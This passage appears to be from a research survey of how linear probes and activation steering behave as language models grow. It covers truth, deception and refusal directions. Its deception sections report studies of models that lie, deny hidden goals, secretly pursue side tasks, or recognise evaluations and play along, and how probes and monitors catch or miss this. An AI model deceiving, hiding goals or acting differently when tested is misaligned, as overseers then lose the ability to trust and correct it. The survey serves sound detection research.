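With 100 active features, the noise is 0.36 at a width of 768 and 0.11 at a width of 8,192, compared with a signal of 1 from the concept itself.

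If the noise follows a bell curve, that improvement cuts the probe error from 1 in 40 at the smaller width to less than 1 in a billion at the larger. But the truth error on Qwen2.5 falls only about threefold over a similar range of widths. Either larger models have more features active at once, or something else, such as missing knowledge, is limiting the probe. A trained probe can also do better than the formula by choosing a direction that avoids the features most likely to interfere.

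This formula matches the power law for truth, probably by coincidence. The width of the Qwen2.5 models grows roughly as N^0.44, so the noise from a fixed number of features would fall as N^(−0.22), the same rate as the truth error. But noise and probe error are different quantities, and the error exponent varies by concept for the same seven models, with the same widths, from 0.16 for policy violation to 0.41 for general harm.

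The best evidence that width reduces interference comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained a small network to compress a list of n feature strengths, x, into m numbers and then rebuild the list:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Each row of W is one feature's direction, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between y and x. Changing a training setting that shrinks or grows the rows of W controlled how many features the network kept.

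When superposition was weak, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss came from the dropped features, so how it fell with width depended on how common they were. When superposition was strong, the network kept nearly all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. Doubling the width then roughly halved the loss across a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the others.

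Training can't get around this by finding a cleverer arrangement. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

With 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, κ is 0.0358 and the typical overlap between two random vectors is 0.0361, so some pair of features must overlap at least about as much as a typical random pair.

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, using each token's row as a stand-in for a feature. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. After they allowed for a part that doesn't depend on size, the prediction loss fell as m^(−0.91), close to the toy model's prediction.

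These tests support the 1/√d rule for tokens at the output. They don't show that it holds for truth or harm in the middle layers, where probes usually work best. Liu and colleagues observe that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to grow mainly by adding layers. If probes improve because streams get wider, the improvement should slow down in that range.

Width is hard to separate from size in general, but Wu and Wei's data show that it can't be the only cause. Across their five families, width predicted CC++'s error about as well as parameter count, and somewhat better on truth alone, while the number of layers was a worse predictor. But Qwen2.5's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have the same width, 5,120, and on all six tasks CC++ needed fewer labels on the larger one to reach an error of 0.10. On jailbreaks, the number fell from 96,000 to 29,000. CC++ had 16 more layers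 to read in the larger model, which may account for some of this. During OLMo-3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the truth error also nearly halved while the width stayed fixed.

### A wider model makes arbitrary labels easier to fit

A linear classifier with enough dimensions can fit labels that mean nothing. Thomas Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the exact amount of room it has. Take n points in d dimensions with no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. There are 2^n ways to give each point one of two labels. The share of these that a linear classifier with an offset can fit perfectly is

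share = 2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Here C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1, and is zero when i is larger than n − 1. The share is 1 when n is at most d + 1. It is one half when n is 2(d + 1), and quickly approaches zero as n grows further.

Suppose a researcher gives 5,000 texts random labels. At a width of 768, a linear probe has essentially no chance of fitting them. It can fit half of all possible labelings of 1,538 texts, but fewer than one in 10^500 labelings of 5,000. At a width of 8,192, it can fit every labeling of the 5,000 texts, so a researcher who looked only at training accuracy would conclude that the wider model represents a concept that doesn't exist. CC++ has even more capacity to fit arbitrary labels. An ordinary linear classifier with as many weights as CC++ has on the largest Qwen2.5 model could fit almost any labeling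 of a million points.

Researchers usually guard against this kind of fitting by testing the probe on new examples. If the labels are random, the expected error on those examples stays at 0.5 whatever the width, even when the probe fits its training set perfectly. Wu and Wei measure all their errors on held-out examples, so this kind of fitting can't explain why the errors fall. The number of labels needed also falls, which is the opposite of what we would expect from such fitting. The last-token probe needs about 1,800 labels to get halfway to its error floor on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and an estimated 15 on the largest. With 15 labels in 8,192 dimensions, a perfect fit to the training set is guaranteed and therefore uninformative, so good results on new statements must come from the activations.

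A probe can do well even on held-out sentences without detecting the property the researcher had in mind, because new sentences often reuse old words and the probe may have memorized each word's label. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address this. The researcher assigns each word a random label, keeps it the same wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a larger model improved both accuracies equally, the gain might come from better memorization of words.

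Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. Their minimal pairs make memorizing words much less useful, and they tested their truth probes on relations that never appeared in training. But spelling still gives away some answers in two of the test relations. One is a person's given name, where the true statement about Genichi Kawakami gives "Gen'ichi" and the false one gives "Angelo". A classifier using such spelling cues reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation without comparing the two statements in a pair. Larger models may also represent spelling more clearly, which could explain a small part of the truth result. Control tasks at each model size would help show how much of the improvement comes from incidental properties of words.

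### The model may not use what the probe finds

A probe can be accurate on new examples and still read something that has no effect on what the model does. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. The simplest test removes a probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from the activation x:

x′ = x − (w·x)w

The model then continues from x′. If its output changes as expected for that concept, the model probably used the information carried by the direction. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use that information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

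In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced how a model computes the score that a probe reads. To follow each feature's contribution through the model, they replaced its MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features. Such tracing normally starts from the next token's score and works backward. They also traced backward from the probe's score, which gave them two sets of features for each prompt. They then removed the features found only in the probe's set, only in the token's set, or in both.

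The results for Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's set | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's set | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both sets | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

More than half of the toxicity probe's score depended on features whose removal never changed Gemma's next token. A model can therefore encode that a quoted message is toxic while the next word depends on other features. The truth probe's score, by contrast, depended mainly on features that also helped determine the next token, which suggests that Gemma was using much of what the probe detected.

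Palit and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across Gemma and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, but that holds only for toxicity. For truth, removing the probe-only features from Llama left its very small score unchanged. The test also covers only the next token, so information it classes as "unused" may still affect a later one.

They also found a link between a probe's accuracy and the computation behind it. In Gemma, they described each layer's traced network with 35 statistics, such as how much of the influence passed through a few features. These statistics predicted the probe's accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for the layer's position alone. Accurate probes tended to occur where a few strong features dominated. If the same pattern held across model sizes, lower probe error would be a sign of simpler computation as well as better detection. But the pattern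 was weaker for truth and weaker in Llama, and two small models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend with size.

Removing the directions that probes find from models of several sizes in one family would show whether larger models use more of that information or just store more of it. The difference matters for explaining why a model produced its output, because the explanation has to rest on information the model uses. It matters less for a monitor that flags toxic text, which can rely on information the model doesn't use as long as the probe remains accurate.

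### Why linear probes work at all

Saurez and colleagues offer a theory of why linear probes work even though the network has many nonlinear steps. They start from the premise that parts of a transformer pass information to each other linearly. Attention heads copy information by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, and the model computes its token scores by multiplying the final activation by another matrix. They argue that any information passed this way must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts.

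Let h(c) be the activation in context c, and suppose a linear readout recovers a feature by computing w·h(c). Two contexts with the same value of the feature must give the same result, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. For a feature with two values, all the relevant information then lies along a single line.

The theorem's definition of a communicable feature already requires that a linear readout can recover it, so the theorem shows little more than that linearly readable features have linear directions. It doesn't prove that truth or toxicity must be such features. An earlier explanation, by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, attributes linear structure to next-token prediction and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

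An experiment by Saurez and colleagues gives the architectural account some independent support. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its usual linear output with a small neural network. The model got about 95 percent of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. In some other training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Evidently, a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable if the output doesn't require it. But this was a tiny model trained on one task, and the middle layers of a language model also feed nonlinear components.

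The theorem's argument applies at any width, so it doesn't predict an effect of model size. A related part of the theory does depend on width. Because a model has far more tokens than dimensions, tokens that share a meaning should also share directions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 65 tokens per dimension at a width of 768 and only about 6 at a width of 8,192. Sharing would therefore be less necessary in wider models, although the theory doesn't specify how much less. The theory also treats other features as nearly perpendicular to the one being read. The interference calculation suggests that this approximation improves with width if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect linear probes to work in both small and large models, but it doesn't predict how quickly they should improve with size.

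## Truth and deception in small and large models

Wu and Wei found that truth becomes easier to read from activations as models grow. Lies may be different, because a probe that seems to identify them might be detecting that a statement is false, that the model believes it is false, or that the model is saying it to mislead someone.

Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A small model might say this because it learned the wrong fact, so it doesn't believe the statement is false. A larger model might know that the capital is Canberra but say "Sydney" because the user wants a wrong answer for a multiple-choice quiz. It believes the statement is false, but it isn't misleading anyone. Suppose another user wants the right answer, and the same model says "Sydney" so that he will lose a bet. Of these three cases, only the last is deception. If the small model said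 "Canberra" to mislead someone, it would be lying even though the statement is true, because it believes the capital is Sydney.

The answer "Sydney" looks the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't label them without knowing something about the model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, regardless of intent. They treat a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence that it does, if the model reliably says it once they remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it in training. The first test needs only the text, but the other two take separate work for each model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the same switch from intent to known falsehood and concludes that it runs into similar difficulties,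 because both depend on what the model believes.

A model can't knowingly misstate a fact it never learned, so the same false sentences may be lies from a large model and mistakes from a small one. This complicates comparisons across model sizes.

### Truth across topics and negations

If a model represents truth in general, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on another. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The statements covered simple facts that the models had very likely learned, such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means.

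In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but the direction that pointed toward truth for "x is larger than y" pointed toward falsehood for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion model, one direction pointed toward truth for both. Probes also transferred better to new datasets in the larger models. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary in the 13- and 70-billion models.

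Marks and Tegmark suggest that a smaller model may represent something like "these two things go together" more strongly than truth. Paris and France go together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France", so a probe that has learned association from plain statements will get the negated ones backward. Something similar happens within the 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities are opposite in the early layers and line up only in later ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on plain statements was nearly perfect on similar statements, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. A comparison between models can therefore depend heavily on which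 layers the researchers read.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear in more capable models.

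The models in this comparison differed in size, generation and instruction tuning. Within each generation the larger model did better, which supports an effect of size. But the newer 8-billion-parameter model matched the older 13-billion-parameter one, and the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model succeeded on one more topic than the untuned model of the same size. The standard for success was also low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. A score far below 0.5 counted as a failure, even though it would show a strong but reversed signal.

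Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. On Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all of them reached 1.0.

A truth direction doesn't require a large model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, produced one in a one-layer toy transformer. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false with false, so the truth of the earlier statements in a text helped predict what came next. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false only much later. This suggests that small models might lag partly because they have memorized too few facts for the distinction to help much, though the experiment followed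 changes over training rather than across model sizes.

Even in a large model, a truth probe doesn't work on every kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies failed on all five. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern, so the larger size hadn't removed the division. Probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training makes models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. A single probe trained on all the types did well on all of them, so they still share some direction.

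### Easier detection and more directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared deception probes on four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and two DeepSeek reasoning models. They had each model argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to an exam question, then trained a probe on the final token's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

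The probes' accuracy was close to chance (50 percent) at 1.5 billion parameters and between 70 and 80 percent in the larger models. It passed 90 percent in the 7-billion DeepSeek model, so a different kind of training improved detection without an increase in size. Boxo and colleagues observe that the larger models also more often followed the instruction to deceive. An evaluator judged 66.5 percent of the responses from the smallest Qwen model deceptive, compared with 79.2 percent from the largest. The researchers filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which should reduce the effect of this difference on the probes. But a small model may not know the correct answer, and then its internal activity could be much the same for honest and dishonest arguments.

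To count the directions that carry the label, the researchers trained a probe, removed its direction from all the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model is therefore easier to monitor, because a single probe works well, but it is harder to erase the information or find every direction that carries it.

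The number of rounds may exceed the number of directions. A probe trained on limited data only estimates the best direction. If the overlap between the estimate and the true direction is 0.3, removing the estimate removes only 0.3², or 9 percent, of the squared signal. If every later probe did equally well, removing 90 percent of a single direction would take about 25 rounds. Estimates from a fixed number of examples tend to be worse in wider models, so the number of rounds could rise with width even if the number of underlying directions stayed the same. Boxo and colleagues show that the label is harder to erase from larger models, but not that larger models have five times as many deception features.

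### Lying or following an instruction to lie

In Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B, according to Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026). That figure describes one model, so it can't show an effect of size. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and also got 0.999 on the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters, so larger models have almost no room to do better on data this easy.

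Kumar's main dataset has 1,000 factual questions. One system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model to answer honestly, and another tells it to give a false answer. When told to give a false answer, the model still gave the correct one in 29 to 41 percent of cases. The probe picked out these correct answers about as well as the actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively on the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe that detected false answers should have failed on the correct ones.

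The probe was therefore detecting the prompt or the model's response to it. Kumar points out that it could still have detected an intention to deceive that failed. The data can't distinguish that from simply recognizing the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, "perfect aliasing", in which a model lies every time the prompt tells it to and never otherwise. The labels "told to lie" and "lied" then match on every example, so more examples of this kind can't show which one the probe has learned.

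Kumar next asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk or formal academic prose, without retraining the probes:

| Gemma 3 size | AUROC, ordinary style | Mean AUROC, eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The probe for the largest model did worst, performing at chance. Kumar argues that this model follows style instructions most faithfully and so overwrites the surface cues the probe had learned. When he added four of the styles to the training data, the probe for the 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.983 on the other four.

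But in that second experiment, the original probe scored 0.921 on the same four even without the added styles, up from 0.485 in the first. Kumar attributes this increase to reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and the added styles for only 0.062. The collapse in the largest model seems to be due more to a bad choice of layer than to the model's size.

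Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because a probe limited to the direction in which the activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, because the full linear probe also uses a single direction and had an AUROC of nearly 1. The result shows only that deception isn't the largest source of variation.

The transfer tests are better evidence against a universal direction. Kumar had two more datasets, one of role-play and one in which answers contradict the model's estimated belief. Across the six ways to train on one of the three datasets and test on another, AUROC averages 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest, so transfer is poor at every size. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception grow further apart with scale, but the average falls only between the two largest models.

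### Lies that don't show in the text

Liars' Bench, a benchmark from Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies that differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that the benchmark's main finding is that a detector that works on one kind of lie often fails on another, especially when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai then tested several kinds of probe on four of the benchmark's datasets, but they used a single 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, so their results don't show whether size has an effect.

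An ordinary linear probe reading two thirds of the way through the model had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model pretended to be something it wasn't, such as a human. It scored 0.56 when the model hid the user's gender, and only 0.13 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score about 0.5, so in that last dataset the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. But when Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether it had just been deceptive and trained a new probe on half of each dataset, the new probe scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the other half. This means the model contained the information, but the first probe, which was trained on other lies, hadn't learned to detect it reliably.

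Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve this with more varied training data, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the model contradicts something it had reason to believe. They tested probes on nine models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family up to 397 billion parameters and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family. One test used records of AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

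In both families with models of more than one size, nearly every probe did better on larger models. Results were far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the rest. The wording of the question also mattered less in larger models, changing the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model but by no more than 0.06 on those with 9 billion or more. On Kimi K3, however, a linear probe reached only 0.89, while more complex probes that combine layers and tokens reached 0.98. Kimi K3 was the only model from its family, so these results don't show whether size caused that gap.

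The same study includes a case that comes close to the Sydney example. Two models, both built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had it, so only its denial was a lie. A probe separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995. It must have detected something about the models themselves, because their words didn't distinguish them.

Another model had a hidden goal only when its prompt identified the user as a paying business customer. In that case, it steered users who asked about renting processors toward a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe flagged 94 percent of these denials, but only 2 percent of its denials when the prompt identified a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the same model's denial can be a lie in one context but not in another.

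For such lies, a probe may add little to asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to admitting and denying a falsehood, even when the model would have chosen to deny it. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, while their most complex probe had 0.908. In another test, where a hint pressured models to change an answer, the probe and the probabilities were both nearly perfect from Qwen3.5-9B upward, but the probe was better on the 2-billion-parameter version. Tests by Saurez, Lee and Har showed the same pattern.

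Detecting a model that sincerely believes something false is a different problem from detecting one that lies. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) uses one probe for intent just before the model answers and another for belief while it answers. The belief probe needed more varied calibration examples to separate a liar from a sincere believer.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts of an agent running on Google's Gemini. The probe's AUROC for false claims was 0.979, but with false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 percent of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1 percent it caught 18.9 percent. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's words, so it had no access to Gemini's beliefs or intentions.

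### Recognizing a test

Researchers nearly always study deception in artificial tests, and a model's ability to recognize such tests is called evaluation awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They used 203 example prompts to find a direction in each model, subtracting average activations for ordinary use from those for tests. They then measured how far the direction's AUROC was from 0.5 on 400 other prompts, at the best layer.

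The models varied in both size and family, but most families had only one or two sizes. The abstract counts 15 models, while the paper names only ten outside the Qwen family, which the researchers excluded after it didn't follow the trend, citing possible contamination of its training data. They give no exponent for the law, which can't hold indefinitely because AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

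Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test with more sizes per family and kept Qwen. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
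| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |

As model size increases, probe performance fluctuates in Qwen2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2. Some of the Qwen differences are small enough to be noise, since an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024 with 200 prompts of each kind. The drop in Gemma is much larger than the standard error. These results are hard to reconcile with one power law for all models.

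The result for the 14-billion-parameter model doesn't support Manek's suggestion that large models may represent the distinction more abstractly, making it readable earlier. A depth of 2 percent is the first of the model's 48 layers, and he recorded activations before each layer's attention, so a token's vector there contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. The direction came from the answer tokens, which at that stage differ only in whether they are A or B. The score of 0.754 therefore probably reflects differences in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts, not recognition of a test.

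The labels used to train a deception probe can be wrong if the model recognizes that it is being tested. For example, a researcher might pressure a model to lie and label the false answer "deceptive". But a model that recognizes the test may be playing along with the researcher rather than trying to mislead anyone.

The probe may also learn to detect tests instead of lies. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of the deceptive examples as tests but only 10 percent of the honest ones. A probe that detects only this recognition will have an AUROC of 0.85 on those examples, but 0.5 on real lies in situations that don't look like tests. If larger models recognize tests more often, that alone will make deception probes seem to improve with size. Chaudhary's and Manek's results don't settle whether larger models recognize tests more often.

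Including honest examples that look like tests and deceptive ones that don't can help researchers separate deception from test recognition. But they then need to know which examples the model recognized as tests, and its output may not mention this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) proposes training a model to write a section sign (§) when it recognizes a test, while never mentioning the test in words. The sign shows researchers which examples the model recognized, without revealing this to a judge that reads only the text.

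## Refusal and steering in small and large models

Removing a direction from a model's activations is one way to test whether the model uses it. Steering is another. A researcher takes a direction v, usually the average activation on examples of a behavior minus the average on counterexamples, and adds it to the residual stream as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The steering strength, α, sets how far the activation h moves along the direction v, and a negative α moves it the opposite way. If v represents politeness and the model uses that direction, a positive α should make its replies more polite.

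Steering is a stricter test than probing because it requires later layers to respond to a direction in the expected way, not just activations along that direction to differ between two groups of texts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, using the concept of whether a number is even or odd. When the model's output matrix was applied to the activations at the best layer, the right word ranked first among about 256,000 tokens for 27 percent of prompts. But adding the direction for "odd" raised that word's probability by less than 0.01, because the direction favored more than 13,000 other tokens over it.

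Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction, because strong steering can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

### One refusal direction or several

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs refusal in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. If refusal depended on nothing else, it would be about as simple in a large model as in a small one.

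Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal but have little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N for which every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

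also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without being the only one that does.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues changed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, since the layers in between are nonlinear. They therefore required that changing one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions still met this stricter condition, though the ones they found later had weaker effects.

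"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" compares Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, it looks for a cone, a range of directions in the model's activations that all control refusal. As the cone was given more dimensions, more of the directions inside it stopped controlling refusal, and this happened sooner in the smaller models. The paper suggests that wider models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. But even a five-dimensional cone needs only five perpendicular directions, which fit easily into 1,536 dimensions. Width could still matter if the directions also have to avoid disturbing other features.

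The search may also favor wide models, because it has more than three times as many numbers to adjust in the largest one. It could find more directions that control refusal even if the model doesn't normally use them. So the comparison suggests that larger models have more ways to control refusal, but not that they have more refusal mechanisms. A similar doubt applies to Boxo and colleagues' deception probes.

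Some "refusal" directions may partly represent harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of a user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also cause refusals, but the two directions had opposite effects in one task the researchers designed. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could easily mix the two concepts, because chat models refuse most harmful requests. The study's refusal rates come from chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the concepts are easier to separate in larger models.

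### Weaker steering in larger Llama-2 models

The best-known claim that steering weakens with scale also concerns refusal. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models. Each question offered a choice between a refusal and a compliant answer. The researchers steered one layer at a time, measured how much the model's choices changed, and recorded the largest effect. They fitted this formula to the results:

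y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. More than 90 percent of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the next fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference. A formula with three constants can match nearly any three points, so the good fit isn't evidence for an exponential law.

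How often the models refused before steering may also have affected the result. Ali and colleagues suspect that chat training had pushed the models most of the way toward refusing, which left less room for steering to increase refusal. A model that already refuses 95 percent of the time can increase its rate by at most 5 percentage points, however well it responds to steering. If the starting rates differ between sizes, the measured effects will differ as well.

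### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A more serious problem is that Ali and colleagues didn't vary the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't.

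Suppose three tokens have M values of 2, 1 and 0, and probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 before steering. At a strength of 2, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.31 and 0.43. At a strength of 4, they become 0.84, 0.14 and 0.03. The middle token becomes more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifts to the token with the highest M. As strength increases further, nearly all the probability goes to one or a few tokens, and the text becomes repetitive.

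Tests on eleven language models support this theory. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in generated text, in which stronger steering usually brings out the concept better but eventually makes the model less fluent and worse at following instructions. The same steering strength might therefore be too low for one model and too high for another.

The number α also means different things in different models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, converts it into a relative strength:

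η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

η is the length of the added vector divided by r, the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. A vector of length 10 gives an η of 0.2 when the activations' average length is 50, but 0.05 when it is 200. Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to a common length, the average for such vectors, which doesn't fix their size relative to the activations.

Comparing models of different depths also requires a common scale for layers. Layer 15 is nearly halfway through a 32-layer model but less than a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. Researchers can compare layers at the same fraction of depth, or find the best layer in each model and report its position.

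Finally, the comparison should limit how much steering harms the model's other abilities. Raj chooses the steering strength that most affects the behavior while keeping losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tests that strength on new questions. Under the 1-point limit, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings still had a clear effect and kept their losses within the limit. Under the 3-point limit, 72.7 percent did. A strength that looks harmless on the data used to choose it may therefore do more damage on other data. Raj's four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so his method could be used to compare model sizes, but his results don't show a trend with size.

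*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths. So two models tested at the same strength, but with vectors built from different numbers of examples, could appear to differ for reasons unrelated to size.

### Results from other models

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda, Ali and colleagues (2025) varied steering strength on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and averaged the results over several behaviors, including honesty and power seeking. Positive steering increased the intended behavior at strengths up to about 2 on the smaller model and about 6 on the larger one. The peak effect was the same, so the larger model's curve looked like the smaller model's curve stretched along the strength axis.

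If Hao and colleagues had tested only one low strength, they would probably have found the larger model harder to steer, even though it could be steered just as far at a higher strength. This could explain some of the decline in Llama-2. The larger model may have needed higher strengths partly because of the units, since they didn't express strength relative to the length of the activations.

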